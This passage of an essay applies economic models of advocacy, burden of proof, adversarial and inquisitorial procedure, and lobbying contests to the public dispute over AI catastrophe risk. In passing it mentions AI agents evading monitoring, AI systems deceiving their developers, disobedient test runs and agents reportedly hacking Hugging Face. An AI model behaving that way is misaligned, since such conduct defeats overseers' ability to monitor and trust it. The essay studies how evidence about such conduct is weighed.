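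A lone investigator who is free to hide evidence makes the opposite mistake. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides can discard one piece and collect the fee for seeming to give the legislature a reason to act. Yet Tirole shows that the freedom to hide evidence can improve decisions. When x is 0.6, an investigator who must disclose everything won't make both searches for any fee. If the investigator looks only for evidence for A, the legislature decides wrongly 60% of the time, judged by what two honest searches would have supported. If the investigator may discard evidence, a fee of a little over 4 makes the second search worthwhile, and the decision is wrong only when both searches succeed, which is 36% of the time. Two advocates would reduce that to zero in the simple model.

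### Taking turns

So far, both advocates have searched at the same time and learned no results until they finished. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives them two rounds. An advocate who finds nothing in the first round becomes less hopeful, because the evidence may not exist. For example, suppose the evidence exists with probability 0.6 and one round of searching finds existing evidence half the time. The chance of success is 0.3 in the first round, but after a failure it is only 0.21 in the second.

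If the advocate for A finds evidence in the first round, the advocate for B can at best preserve the status quo, and will stop searching unless a draw also earns a fee. But draws also occur when neither advocate has done any work, which makes them expensive to reward. To keep both advocates searching for both rounds, each must earn 4.67 for a draw and 9.33 for a win (with K = 1). Each then expects a rent of about 3, compared with none in the one-round model.

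Letting the advocates take turns costs less. The advocate for A searches first and earns 4.76 if A wins. The advocate for B then searches knowing the result, and earns 3.33 for restoring the status quo if the first advocate found evidence, or for a decision in favour of B if not. Neither advocate gets a rent, but each searches for only one round, so they find existing evidence 50% of the time instead of 75%. Giving each advocate two consecutive rounds restores the 75% rate. Each then gets a rent of only about 0.4, but the process takes twice as long.

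In much of the written debate about AI, the two sides take turns. When Alexander replied to Pinker's letter, he knew which four arguments he had to answer. A skeptic reviewing a book warning of AI doom also knows which arguments to answer, and can gain credit just by persuading readers that the book hasn't proved its case.

When conflicting tasks come one after the other, it may even be better to hire one person than two. In a model by Schmitz (2013), success in the first task can make the second harder. Whoever does the second task then earns a larger rent, so a single agent works hard at the first to reach it. The result reverses if effort on the first task, rather than success in it, affects the second.

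### Conviction in place of pay

Nobody designed the incentives of Yudkowsky's and LeCun's camps, which is an obvious objection to applying these results to AI risk. But people who already care about the outcome need less payment, or none. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues one side. Kim also analyzes contracts that pay for information as well as for the decision, so the case for partisans doesn't rest entirely on Tirole's restriction.

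The fee example illustrates why partisans are cheap to hire. Suppose an advocate values each step in the preferred direction at 2, whether from defeat to the status quo or from the status quo to victory. With x = 0.3, searching is worth 0.6 to the advocate even without a fee. The fee only has to cover the remaining 0.4 of the cost, so it falls from 4.76 to 1.90. An advocate who values each step at 3.33 or more will search unpaid.

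Nobody sets the fees in the AI dispute, so nobody raises them when one camp cares too little to search. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary may see little point in spending a career disproving it. In the example, if only the doom camp searched, the legislature would impose strict limits 30% of the time, although a full search would support them only 21% of the time. It would also never remove the existing limits.

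Disagreement can motivate people to search. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who, like the audience, wants a correct decision but starts from a different opinion about the facts. The adviser and the audience have no contract. Che and Kartik intend the model to cover scientists trying to influence public opinion, and their example is Galileo, who worked out the principle of relativity while trying to persuade people that the earth moves.

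Suppose the public gives a 20% probability to the claim that a certain kind of AI system will deceive its developers, and that a test could settle the matter. A researcher who puts the probability at 80% expects the test to move public opinion to 80% on average, a gain of 60 points. A researcher who agrees with the public expects no movement on average, even if she would like the public to be more alarmed. Che and Kartik call the incentive to change the public's mind the persuasion motive. It is strongest in people who disagree with the public about the facts, so it directs effort towards overturning the public's current view. A researcher who puts the probability at 15% would expect to move opinion by only 5 points and would have much less reason to run the test.

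The second motive arises because the audience suspects an adviser with a different opinion of withholding unwelcome results, so the adviser searches harder to have evidence to show. Withholding does deprive the audience of information, and this loss grows with the disagreement. Che and Kartik find that an audience that can choose its adviser should choose someone who disagrees with it at least slightly.

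Stricter rules against withholding results can reduce the amount of research. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) showed that persuaders who share their readers' starting opinion have no reason to look for evidence if they must publish every result. A study that is equally likely to move readers from 10% to 20% or to 0% leaves them at 10% on average, so these persuaders gain from it only if they have some chance of withholding a bad result. Someone in Galileo's position, who starts out disagreeing with readers, would still want to run the study, since the persuasion motive doesn't depend on being able to hide anything.

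### When a second partisan reduces the search

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision-maker sets the fees in advance and can raise them until both advocates search. Experts search less when a rival joins them in Kartik and colleagues' model, which assumes instead that the experts care only about what the audience believes and that the audience can't commit to paying them.

The lost effort can outweigh what the rival contributes. In the earlier safety-test example, each camp had a 60% chance of knowing the result and published only what suited it. If the skeptic camp is alone, an audience that has to bet on the result should bet on "bad" whenever the camp is silent, and it loses 20% of its bets. With both camps, the audience has to guess when neither publishes, so it still loses 20%. The second camp makes the audience's probability estimates more accurate on average but doesn't win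 it any more bets. If competition also reduces each camp's chance of running the test to 50%, the audience loses 25%.

A rival also affects what each side publishes after the search is over. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) found that the direction of the effect depends on whether publishing or hiding costs more. If publishing is costly, because lawyers must vet the documents or competitors might learn from them, each side publishes less when the other reveals more. A side with a mildly favourable result can save the expense and rely on its rival's evidence to correct the audience's suspicion of its silence. The audience can therefore be worse off with two opposed sources than with one, which the economists present as a qualification to the standard argument for adversarial procedure.

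If hiding information costs money, each side publishes more when the other reveals more, and a second source always helps. One example of such a cost is the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. By this reasoning, penalties for concealing safety results would make a second camp more useful.

Competition can also produce too much searching. *Extremists into Truthtellers*, by Bonardi, Cadot and Cottier, models a firm with a lot at stake and a consumer group with less at stake and more moderate aims. In the model, the two always spend too much on producing information. But in some circumstances the firm gives the government unbiased information to insure against a complete victory for the consumers. An AI company that feared a ban might have a similar reason to support honest research that pointed to moderate rules.

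### Who has a reason to look both ways

Several prominent figures in the AI dispute have publicly committed themselves to one answer. If Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that the danger was small, they would have to disown their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LeCun, who runs an AI company, would have to retract his public assurances if he concluded that the danger was large. They all have strong reasons to look for evidence for their own view and to expose weaknesses in the opposing one.

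A researcher who finds strong evidence for both sides is in a weaker position than a partisan. Suppose someone shows that AI agents often evade monitoring, and also that an inexpensive fix stops most of them from doing so. A legislature that weighs both findings may change nothing. A funder who judges research by its effect on policy will then see no more result than if the researcher had done no work. Each side can still use parts of such work. Field's survey of AI experts, for example, contains one result that a doom advocate would want to quote and another that a skeptic would.

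Curiosity could make up for the missing reward. Let r be the satisfaction or professional credit that the lone investigator gets from each piece of evidence, whatever the decision. The investigator will make both searches if

r ≥ K/x − (1 − 2x)w

If no fee depends on the decision, r must be at least 3.33 when x is 0.3 and K is 1. A fee of 5 for changing the decision lowers the minimum r to 1.33, since the fee also rewards searching. But when x is 0.6, the same fee raises the minimum from 1.67 to 2.67. Where evidence is easy to find, rewarding neutral researchers for their influence on policy makes them less likely to look at both sides.

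Tests of AI behaviour may well be like this. With enough attempts, a competent researcher can often find conditions in which an agent misbehaves and others in which a safeguard works. Researchers much more rarely find evidence about extinction that is strong enough to change a legislature's decision by itself. With x at 0.1, a lone investigator would cost 2.25 and two advocates 2, so advocates would save little. The case for partisans is therefore stronger for questions that researchers can test now than for the forecast the two camps mainly disagree about.

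Academic reputation can reward a careful two-sided paper directly, which is the kind of reward that Tirole set aside, but it may not always improve research. Xu (2011) modelled an expert who shares the audience's interests but worries about being mistaken for a biased one. The expert acquires better information only if this worry is moderate. Presumably, someone desperate not to look partisan will avoid conclusions that partisans also reach, and so has little use for evidence supporting those conclusions. An AI researcher who dreads being called a doomer or an industry apologist might have this problem.

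The most direct solution is to pay for evidence on either side. AI companies and research groups already commission specialised work from experts. For example, OpenAI hired software developers to check the tasks in a coding benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI contracts with mathematicians to write original problems. In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) asks how a buyer should pay an expert for conclusive evidence when the expert already has a private opinion about the answer. Even equal rewards for both sides lead experts to look for evidence of what they already believe, because they think they are most likely to find it and be paid.

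Suppose an expert is 70% confident that a safety test measures what it should. A buyer who knew this would prefer a search for proof that the test is flawed, since such proof would change the decision. If the search finds existing proof half the time, the buyer will make the wrong decision 15% of the time. An equally thorough search for proof that the test is sound would not help. If it failed, the probability that the test was sound would drop only to 54%, so the buyer would use the test either way and be wrong 30% of the time, the same as with no search. If the search for proof of soundness could find existing proof 80% of the time, a failure would lower the probability to 32%. The buyer would then reject the test after a failed search, and the overall error rate would be 14%.

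Zou finds that equal rewards for evidence on either side are best when searching is cheap, because experts then search thoroughly enough that failing to find evidence is informative. When searching is expensive, the buyer should reward evidence for one side only, even though the buyer cares equally about both. Some experts who hold the opposite view then look for evidence against their own opinion. The buyer makes more mistakes than with equal rewards, but saves enough in payments to justify them.

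## Judges who hear the parties and judges who investigate

Paid advocates may search more thoroughly than a neutral investigator, but someone still has to decide what to do with the evidence. Economists who have compared adversarial and inquisitorial judges have found that each works better under some conditions.

Real adversarial and inquisitorial courts differ less than these models do. Demougin and Fluet (2007) point out in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in inquisitorial countries. The main difference is that judges there question the parties and tell them what evidence is missing.

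### How a burden of proof makes silence informative

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator knew as much, on average, as the two parties. Its advantage came from the burden of proof, which lets an arbitrator learn from a contest that looks inconclusive.

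A simplified version of the argument uses the earlier safety test, in which good and bad results are equally likely and each camp publishes only results that suit it. This time, the skeptic camp has a 0.8 chance of knowing the result and the doom camp has a 0.4 chance. A judge who investigates alone has a 0.6 chance of learning the result, the average of the two, and otherwise has to guess.

| How the judge decides | Wrong decisions |
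|---|---|
| Investigates alone | 20% |
| Hears both camps and tosses a coin if both are silent | 20% |
| Hears both camps and rules against the skeptic camp if both are silent | 10% |
| Hears both camps and rules against the doom camp if both are silent | 30% |

Both camps are silent 60% of the time when the result is bad and 20% of the time when it is good. Silence therefore makes a bad result three times as likely as a good one. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the better-informed skeptic camp rules wrongly only when the result is good and that camp never learned it.

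In this example, the error rate depends entirely on the better-informed camp. Raising the doom camp's chance of knowing from 0.4 to 0.8 doesn't change the error rate, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 removes all the remaining errors. The 1996 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* attributes the adversarial advantage to increasing returns of this kind. A lone judge's returns are constant, since each 10-point increase in the judge's chance of knowing cuts the error rate by 5 points.

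In the example, the advantage disappears if the two camps are equally well informed, and both kinds of judge err 20% of the time. A judge who is wrong about which camp knows more does worse than one who tosses a coin. The comparison assumes that the investigator can't read the camps' files. If the camps learn the result independently, a judge who could read both files would know it 88% of the time and err 6% of the time. Shin's result is therefore not an argument against giving investigators the power to compel disclosure.

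Demougin and Fluet analysed a related case in which a patient sues a physician. Both have a basic file, and either may also have a second, more revealing one. One basic file has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 for carelessness, which on its own slightly favours the physician. But if the physician has an 80% chance of holding the second file and the patient only 60%, the physician's failure to produce it raises the ratio to about 1.2, and the physician should lose. Another basic file favours the patient with a ratio of 1.72. If the patient instead has the 80% chance, that ratio falls to 0.95 when nobody produces the second file.

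A burden of proof can also be self-confirming. If producing the second file costs money, a physician who expects to win without it won't produce it, so the court can infer little from its absence. But if the physician expects to lose without the file and still doesn't produce it, that suggests it wouldn't help. Demougin and Fluet show that when both parties are likely to have the file, a court can settle into either pattern, including the worse one. Higher courts or legislators can prevent this by fixing the burden in advance. A more active judge can do so during the case, as German judges do when they warn a party that it will probably lose without more convincing evidence.

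### Two extremes or the average of everything

Shin's clear preference for the adversarial procedure doesn't hold in every model. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither procedure dominates the other. They treated each as a way of estimating a number from costly evidence. The inquisitorial judge averages all the findings, while the adversarial judge relies on each party's most favourable finding.

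Suppose each party makes 20 findings. The adversarial judge takes the point halfway between the two extremes, and the inquisitorial judge averages all 40. If the findings scatter symmetrically around the truth, both methods are right on average, so the better one has the smaller variance (average squared error).

| How the findings scatter around the truth | Variance of the halfway point | Variance of the mean of all 40 |
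|---|---|---|
| Evenly, over an interval of length 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

With n findings a side, the variances in the first row are:

halfway point: n/[2(n + 1)²(n + 2)]

mean: 1/(24n)

When findings are scattered evenly between two sharp edges, the highest of 20 lies, on average, only about 0.05 below the upper edge and the lowest about 0.05 above the lower edge, so the point halfway between them is usually close to the centre. This method needs enough findings to get near the edges, and with only two to seven a side, the mean is still more accurate. A bell curve has no edges, so the most extreme finding may be an outlier. The many findings near the middle are a good guide to the centre, and discarding them makes the variance of the estimate more than five times as large.

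The range of honest findings has sharp edges when something limits how far a finding can be from the truth, as with readings from an instrument whose maximum error is known. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no such limit. The midpoint between LeCun's 0% and Yudkowsky's almost 100% is about 50%, and it would stay there even if everyone else who has published a p(doom) changed their mind. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, but these bounds are the same whether the danger is large or small, so an advocate who reaches one reveals nothing about the danger.

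The calculation also assumes that both parties search equally hard, since a party with more findings to choose from will have a more extreme one to show. It applies to the selection of evidence, but parties may also argue over how to interpret evidence they share. In those disputes, adversarial decisions lean towards the less likely and more extreme interpretation, according to *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016).

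### The price of testimony

Hearing people costs money, and some of it pays for exaggeration. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, compare the procedures on this basis. Two parties know the true value of some quantity, such as the damages one owes the other. Testifying costs each of them a fixed amount γ plus half the square of the exaggeration. A wrong decision costs society θ times the square of the error. The inquisitorial judge in this model doesn't search for evidence but decides in advance how many parties to hear. If the variance of the true value is σ², the expected costs are:

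hear nobody: θσ²

hear one party: γ + 1/2

hear both parties: 2γ + 1/4

A party exaggerates by one unit when it testifies alone and by half a unit when both parties testify. The judge expects the exaggeration and corrects for it, so the decision is right in both cases. An adversarial judge lets the parties choose whether to testify, and they stay silent unless the truth is more than γ away from what the judge expected.

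The table gives the expected costs for a bell curve with σ = 1 and a fixed cost of 0.5.

| Weight on accuracy (θ) | Inquisitorial judge's best choice | Inquisitorial cost | Adversarial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hear nobody | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | Hear nobody | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | Hear one party | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 30 | Hear one party | 1.00 | 1.38 |

The adversarial procedure costs less over the wide range of cases where accuracy is moderately important, because the parties volunteer testimony only when the truth would surprise the judge. If accuracy hardly matters, even that testimony isn't worth its cost. If accuracy matters enormously, the small errors that result from the parties' silence do serious harm, and only an inquisitorial judge can summon a party that would rather not testify. Emons and Fluet suggest that a judge who could refuse testimony, demand it or leave the choice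 to the parties would have the advantages of both procedures.

Summoning the parties works in this model because they know the truth. A judge who summoned Yudkowsky and LeCun would get two opinions about the future, so the argument for compulsion is much weaker for them than for a company that has already run a safety test and knows the result. This is so even though a mistake about AI catastrophe could be about as harmful as a mistake can be, which seems to favour the inquisitorial judge.

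Which procedure is better also depends on who pays for the investigation. Demougin and Deffains model criminal trials in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* and find that the adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas adversarial parties can spend only what they have.

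The discussion so far has assumed an honest judge, but Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, considers one who may be biased or incompetent. If the judge has wide discretion, opposed parties should gather the evidence, because they have an incentive to appeal abusive decisions. If the judge is bound by strict rules, a higher authority can check whether the decision follows them, and a neutral investigator can gather the evidence without hiding any of it. Palumbo finds that opposed parties and wide discretion work better when searches for evidence are likely to succeed, because concealment by the parties then does little harm. Strict rules and a neutral investigator work better when evidence is hard to find.

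This suggests different arrangements for different parts of the AI dispute. Opposed researchers can find plenty of evidence about how agents behave in tests, so a regulator could let them argue their cases and then use its own judgment. Evidence about extinction is much scarcer, so a neutral body and a rule fixed in advance look more attractive there, though it is hard to write a sensible rule for an event that nobody has observed.

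### What cross-examination adds

Defenders of adversarial trials usually point to cross-examination. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal historian John Langbein dismissed this in 1985 as "nothing more than an article of faith". Judge Marvin Frankel complained in 1980 that a skilful cross-examiner can "make a truthful witness look like a liar", which Wigmore himself had admitted. Fluet and Lanzi, who quote all three, note that there has been no theory of how cross-examination works and little evidence that it is effective.

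In their own model, the cross-examiner asks questions that a party with something to hide is more likely to answer badly, though an honest party may answer badly too. Broader questions draw more bad answers from both kinds of party. The cross-examiner wants as many bad answers as possible, and so broadens the questions until a bad answer is only just damaging enough to change the court's mind.

Suppose a skeptic publishes a favourable finding in each of 100 disputes. In 70 of them the skeptic has disclosed everything and deserves to win, and in the other 30 the skeptic is hiding a result that should reverse the decision. A court that asks no questions rules for the skeptic every time and is wrong 30 times. Now suppose cross-examination trips up 24 of the 30 concealers and 24 of the 70 honest skeptics. A skeptic who fails is equally likely to be honest or concealing, and the court resolves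 ties against the skeptic, so it reverses all 48 decisions. This corrects 24 mistakes but adds 24 new ones, so the court is still wrong 30 times.

Cross-examination makes matters worse by discouraging both sides from searching for evidence. The party being questioned has less to gain from finding it, since that party may lose anyway, and the opponent has less need to find its own because it may win by asking questions.

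Re-examination lets the first party's lawyer ask the question that the cross-examiner avoided. In the example, it might clear 20 of the 24 honest skeptics and 6 of the 24 concealers. The court would then be wrong 16 times, about 12 concealers and 4 honest skeptics. A cross-examiner who expects re-examination also asks narrower questions. Fluet and Lanzi find that a neutral judge who can ask the same questions would produce the same outcome.

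They give two numerical examples with the same evidence and search costs but different kinds of questions. In the second, concealment is easier to infer from the answers.

| Procedure | Honest parties who fail | Concealing parties who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Example 1: cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Example 1: with re-examination | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
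| Example 2: cross-examination only | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Example 2: with re-examination | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Re-examination always improves on cross-examination alone, but in the second example the court would still do better to allow no questions. In the first example, the gain over no questioning is less than one percentage point. A court that had the evidence itself would be right 85% of the time. The loss of search effort explains much of this shortfall. In the first example, cross-examination alone lowers the defendant's chance of finding the evidence from 50% to 31%, and re-examination raises it only to 41%.

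Public argument about AI includes much cross-examination but little re-examination. A safety researcher who concedes in an interview that she can't rule out a flaw in her test tells the audience almost nothing unless someone asks how likely the flaw is. A hostile book review has the same problem unless the author replies. Alexander and Pinker did better by exchanging letters, because each could explain an answer that the other had made look bad.

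### Courts and panels for technical questions

Judges in technical cases can appoint their own experts. Botelho notes that Congress expressly gave American federal courts this power in civil cases in 1975, but that many people doubt whether any expert is neutral on a scientific question. An inquisitorial judge who appoints one biased expert may be worse off than an adversarial judge who hears one from each side.

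In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court, which would bring the adversarial method into science policy. Scientists would argue each side of a technical dispute and cross-examine each other. Scientists from neighbouring fields would act as judges, ruling only on questions of fact and leaving questions of value to elected politicians. A presidential advisory task force recommended an experiment in 1976, but the federal government never set up the court. When the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers fighting a power line, the two sides couldn't agree on its terms, and it never sat.

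A science court on AI would have the same trouble separating facts from everything else. LeCun and Yampolskiy already agree about the present state of the technology, so the judges could quickly record those facts and would be left with two forecasts. Cross-examination might expose a weak assumption in either, but it couldn't establish which was right. The court would be more useful for narrower disputes, such as whether OpenAI's agents were following instructions when they hacked Hugging Face, or whether a safety test measures what its designers say it does.

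The main international bodies on AI risk are closer to the inquisitorial model. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it from published research. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members to summarise research on AI without prescribing policy. The members of both groups choose which evidence to examine, as an investigating judge does. A skeptic may fairly ask how neutral that choice is, since Bengio has himself warned of catastrophe from AI.

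The International AI Safety Report describes where experts disagree and doesn't settle on one probability of catastrophe, which avoids a false consensus. But a panel that reports only the range of expert opinion behaves like Kobayashi and Froeb's adversarial judge, because the two most extreme experts determine the range. To keep the advantage of the inquisitorial method, the panel would also have to report how many experts hold each view and why.

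Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute go further and run their own experiments on AI systems. In the first example above, a lone investigator has to learn the result more than 80% of the time to beat a judge who hears both sides and puts the burden of proof on the better-informed one. An institute that sees only what a company chooses to share may not reach that standard. It could still help an adversarial process by giving the company's critics evidence they couldn't obtain themselves.

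### Who should have to prove what about AI

Marcus and Soares disagree about whether the doom camp must explain how a superintelligence would kill everyone, which is in effect a disagreement about who has the burden of proof. Who should bear it depends on whether the burden is meant to extract information, limit the damage from mistakes or make developers careful.

A regulator who wants to extract information should put the burden of proof on the better-informed side. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of knowing the result of a safety test and its outside critics have a 10% chance, with good and bad results equally likely. The regulator is wrong 2.5% of the time if silence counts against the company and 45% of the time if it counts against the critics. If the company withholds half of its good results for innocent reasons, the error rate with the burden on the company rises to 26%, which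 is still lower than 45%. Announcing the rule in advance also gives companies with good results a reason to publish them.

The same reasoning gives almost no guidance about extinction, because neither camp is likely to have decisive proof. Suppose each camp has a 5% chance of having such proof if it is right, and the two answers are equally likely. The judge is then wrong 47.5% of the time whichever side bears the burden of proof, and that side loses 97.5% of the time. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on which camp has to prove its case. If the doom camp does, the judge will almost always find "no catastrophe".

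A burden of proof also changes how hard each side searches for evidence. In the version of Fluet and Lanzi's model without questioning, the party with the burden has an 86% chance of finding the evidence and its opponent has a 50% chance, even though the judge begins with no opinion. Requiring companies to demonstrate safety could therefore make them the better-informed side even where they weren't before. But if no amount of research could meet the required standard, companies would have no reason to search, and the rule would amount to a ban.

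The stakes may justify acting on a probability well below 50%. Let restricting a harmless technology cost 1, and failing to restrict a dangerous one cost H. Restriction is then worthwhile if

p(doom) > 1/(1 + H)

The reader who ended at 18% after hearing both camps should support restrictions if H is 9, which puts the threshold at 10%, but not if H is 3, which puts it at 25%. The doom camp would lose in either case under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether the doom camp has proved enough.

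Demougin and Fluet have a separate aim in mind, which is to make people careful. In their example, when all the evidence is available, the court holds a careless physician liable 46% of the time and a careful one 20%. If liability costs 100, carelessness adds 26 to the expected bill, so the physician takes any precaution that costs less than 26. To maximise this difference, the court must start from even odds and ignore what it knows about how physicians generally behave. For the same reason, it wouldn't hold a random concertgoer liable for gatecrashing merely because 600 of the 1,000 people present hadn't paid. Such a court makes more mistakes than it has to, because its purpose is to influence conduct.

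Even odds would be a poor starting point for a forecast. A reader who copied a court by starting there would have finished at 67% instead of 18% after hearing the same two cases. A legislature can reasonably require developers to prove that their systems are safe, even if it believes that most systems are safe. But a developer's failure to do so is not in itself an estimate of the danger.

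## What unequal funding and attention do to the verdict

Froeb and Kobayashi's naive jury can reach the right answer when both sides have equal stakes and evidence costs them the same. The AI dispute meets neither condition. A few donors have each given $25 million to a political group that wants light regulation, and an AI company can test its own unreleased models far more cheaply than any outsider can.

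### A multiplier for unequal sides

In the earlier coin-tossing example, the doom camp published H disobedient test runs, the skeptic camp published T obedient ones, and p was the true rate of disobedience. This time, moving the audience's estimate from one end of the scale to the other is worth S₁ to the doom camp and S₂ to the skeptic camp, and each run costs them c₁ and c₂. Each camp still publishes until the next item is worth just what it costs:

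doom camp: S₁T/(H + T)² = c₁/p

skeptic camp: S₂H/(H + T)² = c₂/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

H/T = r × p/(1 − p), where r = (S₁/S₂) × (c₂/c₁)

The naive audience ends at the true odds multiplied by r. If the true rate is 20%, the results are:

| r | Audience's final estimate |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2% |
| 1/4 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |

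The multiplier is the number of runs the doom camp makes for each skeptic run. Suppose a run costs either camp 0.002, but the doom camp's stake is 4 and the skeptic camp's is 1. The doom camp makes 500 runs and finds 100 disobedient ones. The skeptic camp makes only 125 runs but also finds 100 to publish, because obedience is common. The audience sees 100 of each and settles on 50%.

In that example the doom camp spends four times as much money as its rival. But if the stakes are equal and the doom camp pays a quarter of what its rival pays per run, the two camps spend the same amount. They still make 500 and 125 runs and still leave the audience at 50%, so comparing budgets isn't enough to tell whether a contest is fair.

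An audience that knows r can divide the odds by it. If each side publishes 100 items and r is 4, even odds become 1 to 4, which is the right answer. The camps can't undo this correction by adjusting how much they publish, because it changes the value of an additional item by the same factor for both. In this example, each camp publishes 64 items instead of 100, so the ratio between them stays the same.

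If the audience doesn't know r, it can't work out the true rate from the counts alone. If r could be 1/4, 1 or 4, a count of 100 against 100 fits a true rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, respectively. More evidence doesn't help, since doubling both stakes doubles the number of items on each side and leaves their ratio unchanged.

This gives an audience a reason to care who pays for research and advocacy, even if it intends to judge every item on its merits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing the source of their money. When funding is hidden, an audience can't correct for the advantage it gives one side.

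The stakes in the formula are those of the people who pay. If the doom camp is right, everyone has an enormous stake in the answer, but each person gains by letting somebody else fund the tests. A small group of investors with billions of dollars at risk can organise more easily. So r can be far from the ratio of humanity's stakes in the two conclusions.

### How much effort can outweigh the truth

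Economists who study lawsuits and lobbying use contest functions, which turn each side's effort into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, propose one for litigation, in which the plaintiff's success depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the effort each side invests. In odds, a function of this kind is

odds of success = (ratio of efforts)ᵃ × (odds of fault)ᵇ

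Here a measures how strongly effort affects the verdict, and b measures how strongly the truth affects it. If both are 1 and effort is the number of test runs, this is the same as the earlier coin-tossing model. If each side chooses its effort in its own interest, the ratio of efforts is r.

The table applies the formula to a true rate of 20%, with stakes of 4 and 1, equal costs and b equal to 1.

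| Decisiveness of effort (a) | Result | Total spending by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.24 |

Hirshleifer and Osborne judge a legal system by how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault and by how little the parties spend in total. In this example, making effort less decisive helps on both counts, and a court can do that by limiting the pages and hours each side may use. But the result also depends on b, the weight on the truth. If the defendant is 20% at fault, even two equally matched sides produce a plaintiff's success of 33% when b is 0.5 and 6% when b is 2.

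In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2007) derive contest functions from how an audience reasons. The audience applies Bayes' rule to the evidence without considering who produced it or why. Skaperdas and Vaidya think this is a reasonable approximation for juries, voters and consumers, and cite psychological research showing that people consider only a few of the possible motives behind a message.

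A simple version of their formula is

new odds = old odds × bias × advantage of the truth × ratio of resources

The truth's advantage is t/(1 − t), where t, between 1/2 and 1, measures how much easier it is to produce evidence for the side that is right. Suppose the doom camp is right and the reader who starts at odds of 1 to 9 has no bias.

| Doom camp's resources relative to the skeptic camp's | Final estimate if t = 0.6 | Final estimate if t = 0.9 |
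|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4% | 20% |
| Equal | 14% | 50% |
| Four times | 40% | 80% |

When t is 0.6, the truth has an advantage of only a factor of 1.5, so a rival with four times the resources outweighs it. The reader hears both cases, and their credence in the truth falls from 10% to 4%. To overcome that handicap, t must be above 0.8. This seems the more realistic model for much of the AI dispute, where a persuasive essay takes about the same resources to write on either side and t is presumably close to 1/2.

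Starting opinions also last longer under this formula. In the coin-tossing model, the camps kept producing items until an ordinary prejudice no longer affected the result. Here, only the ratio of the two sides' evidence counts, so two readers who start at different odds stay just as far apart.

The resources in Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contested Persuasion* include offices, databases, expertise and access to the decision-maker, as well as cash. They suggest that bias can also come from the "cultural capture" of regulators, who have come to see the world as the industry does, and from the media through which the audience hears the evidence. Their decision-maker doesn't discount a lobbyist's advantage in resources, and they think this may be a major way that money leads to favourable policy.

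When the audience has to pick a side, a small imbalance in resources can have a large effect on the verdict. If both camps know exactly where the audience starts, a slightly richer camp could win every vote by moving it just past 50%, without changing anyone's probability very much. If the camps are unsure where the audience starts, the richer one wins more often, but not every time.

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive another formula for cases in which each side finds either one piece of evidence or nothing. A side's chance of winning then depends on the difference between the two sides' chances of finding evidence, not on their ratio. In a simple symmetric version, a side with an 80% chance of finding evidence beats a side with a 40% chance 70% of the time. If the chances are 20% and 10%, the ratio is the same, but the first side wins only 55% of the time. A funding advantage therefore helps little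 when spending rarely produces evidence, which may well be true of the search for decisive evidence about extinction.

### When one side's spending changes the other's

Extra spending by one side can raise or lower the other side's spending. Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, found that in equilibrium the underdog's spending leads the favourite to spend more, while the favourite's spending deters the underdog. One more argument is most likely to change the verdict in a close case. Extra spending by the underdog makes the case closer and gives the favourite a reason to respond, but extra spending by the favourite makes it more lopsided, so the underdog has less reason to spend.

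In Katz's simplest example, the merits are even and a side that spends X against Y wins with probability X/(X + Y). If the prize is worth 100, the best reply to X is to spend 10√X − X:

| One side spends | The other's best reply |
|---|---|
| 9 | 21 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 49 | 21 |

A poor camp that finds a new donor should therefore expect its rival to raise more money too. Katz also showed that the ratio of each side's stakes to its costs, which determines r, determines how much that side spends.

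The coin-tossing model behaves similarly. Suppose the camps start equal, with 80 runs each, and then the skeptic camp's costs quadruple. If the true rate of disobedience is 20%, the audience's estimate rises to 50%, which makes the contest closer, so the doom camp increases its runs from 80 to 125. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate rises to 94%, which nearly decides the contest, so the doom camp cuts its runs to 28.

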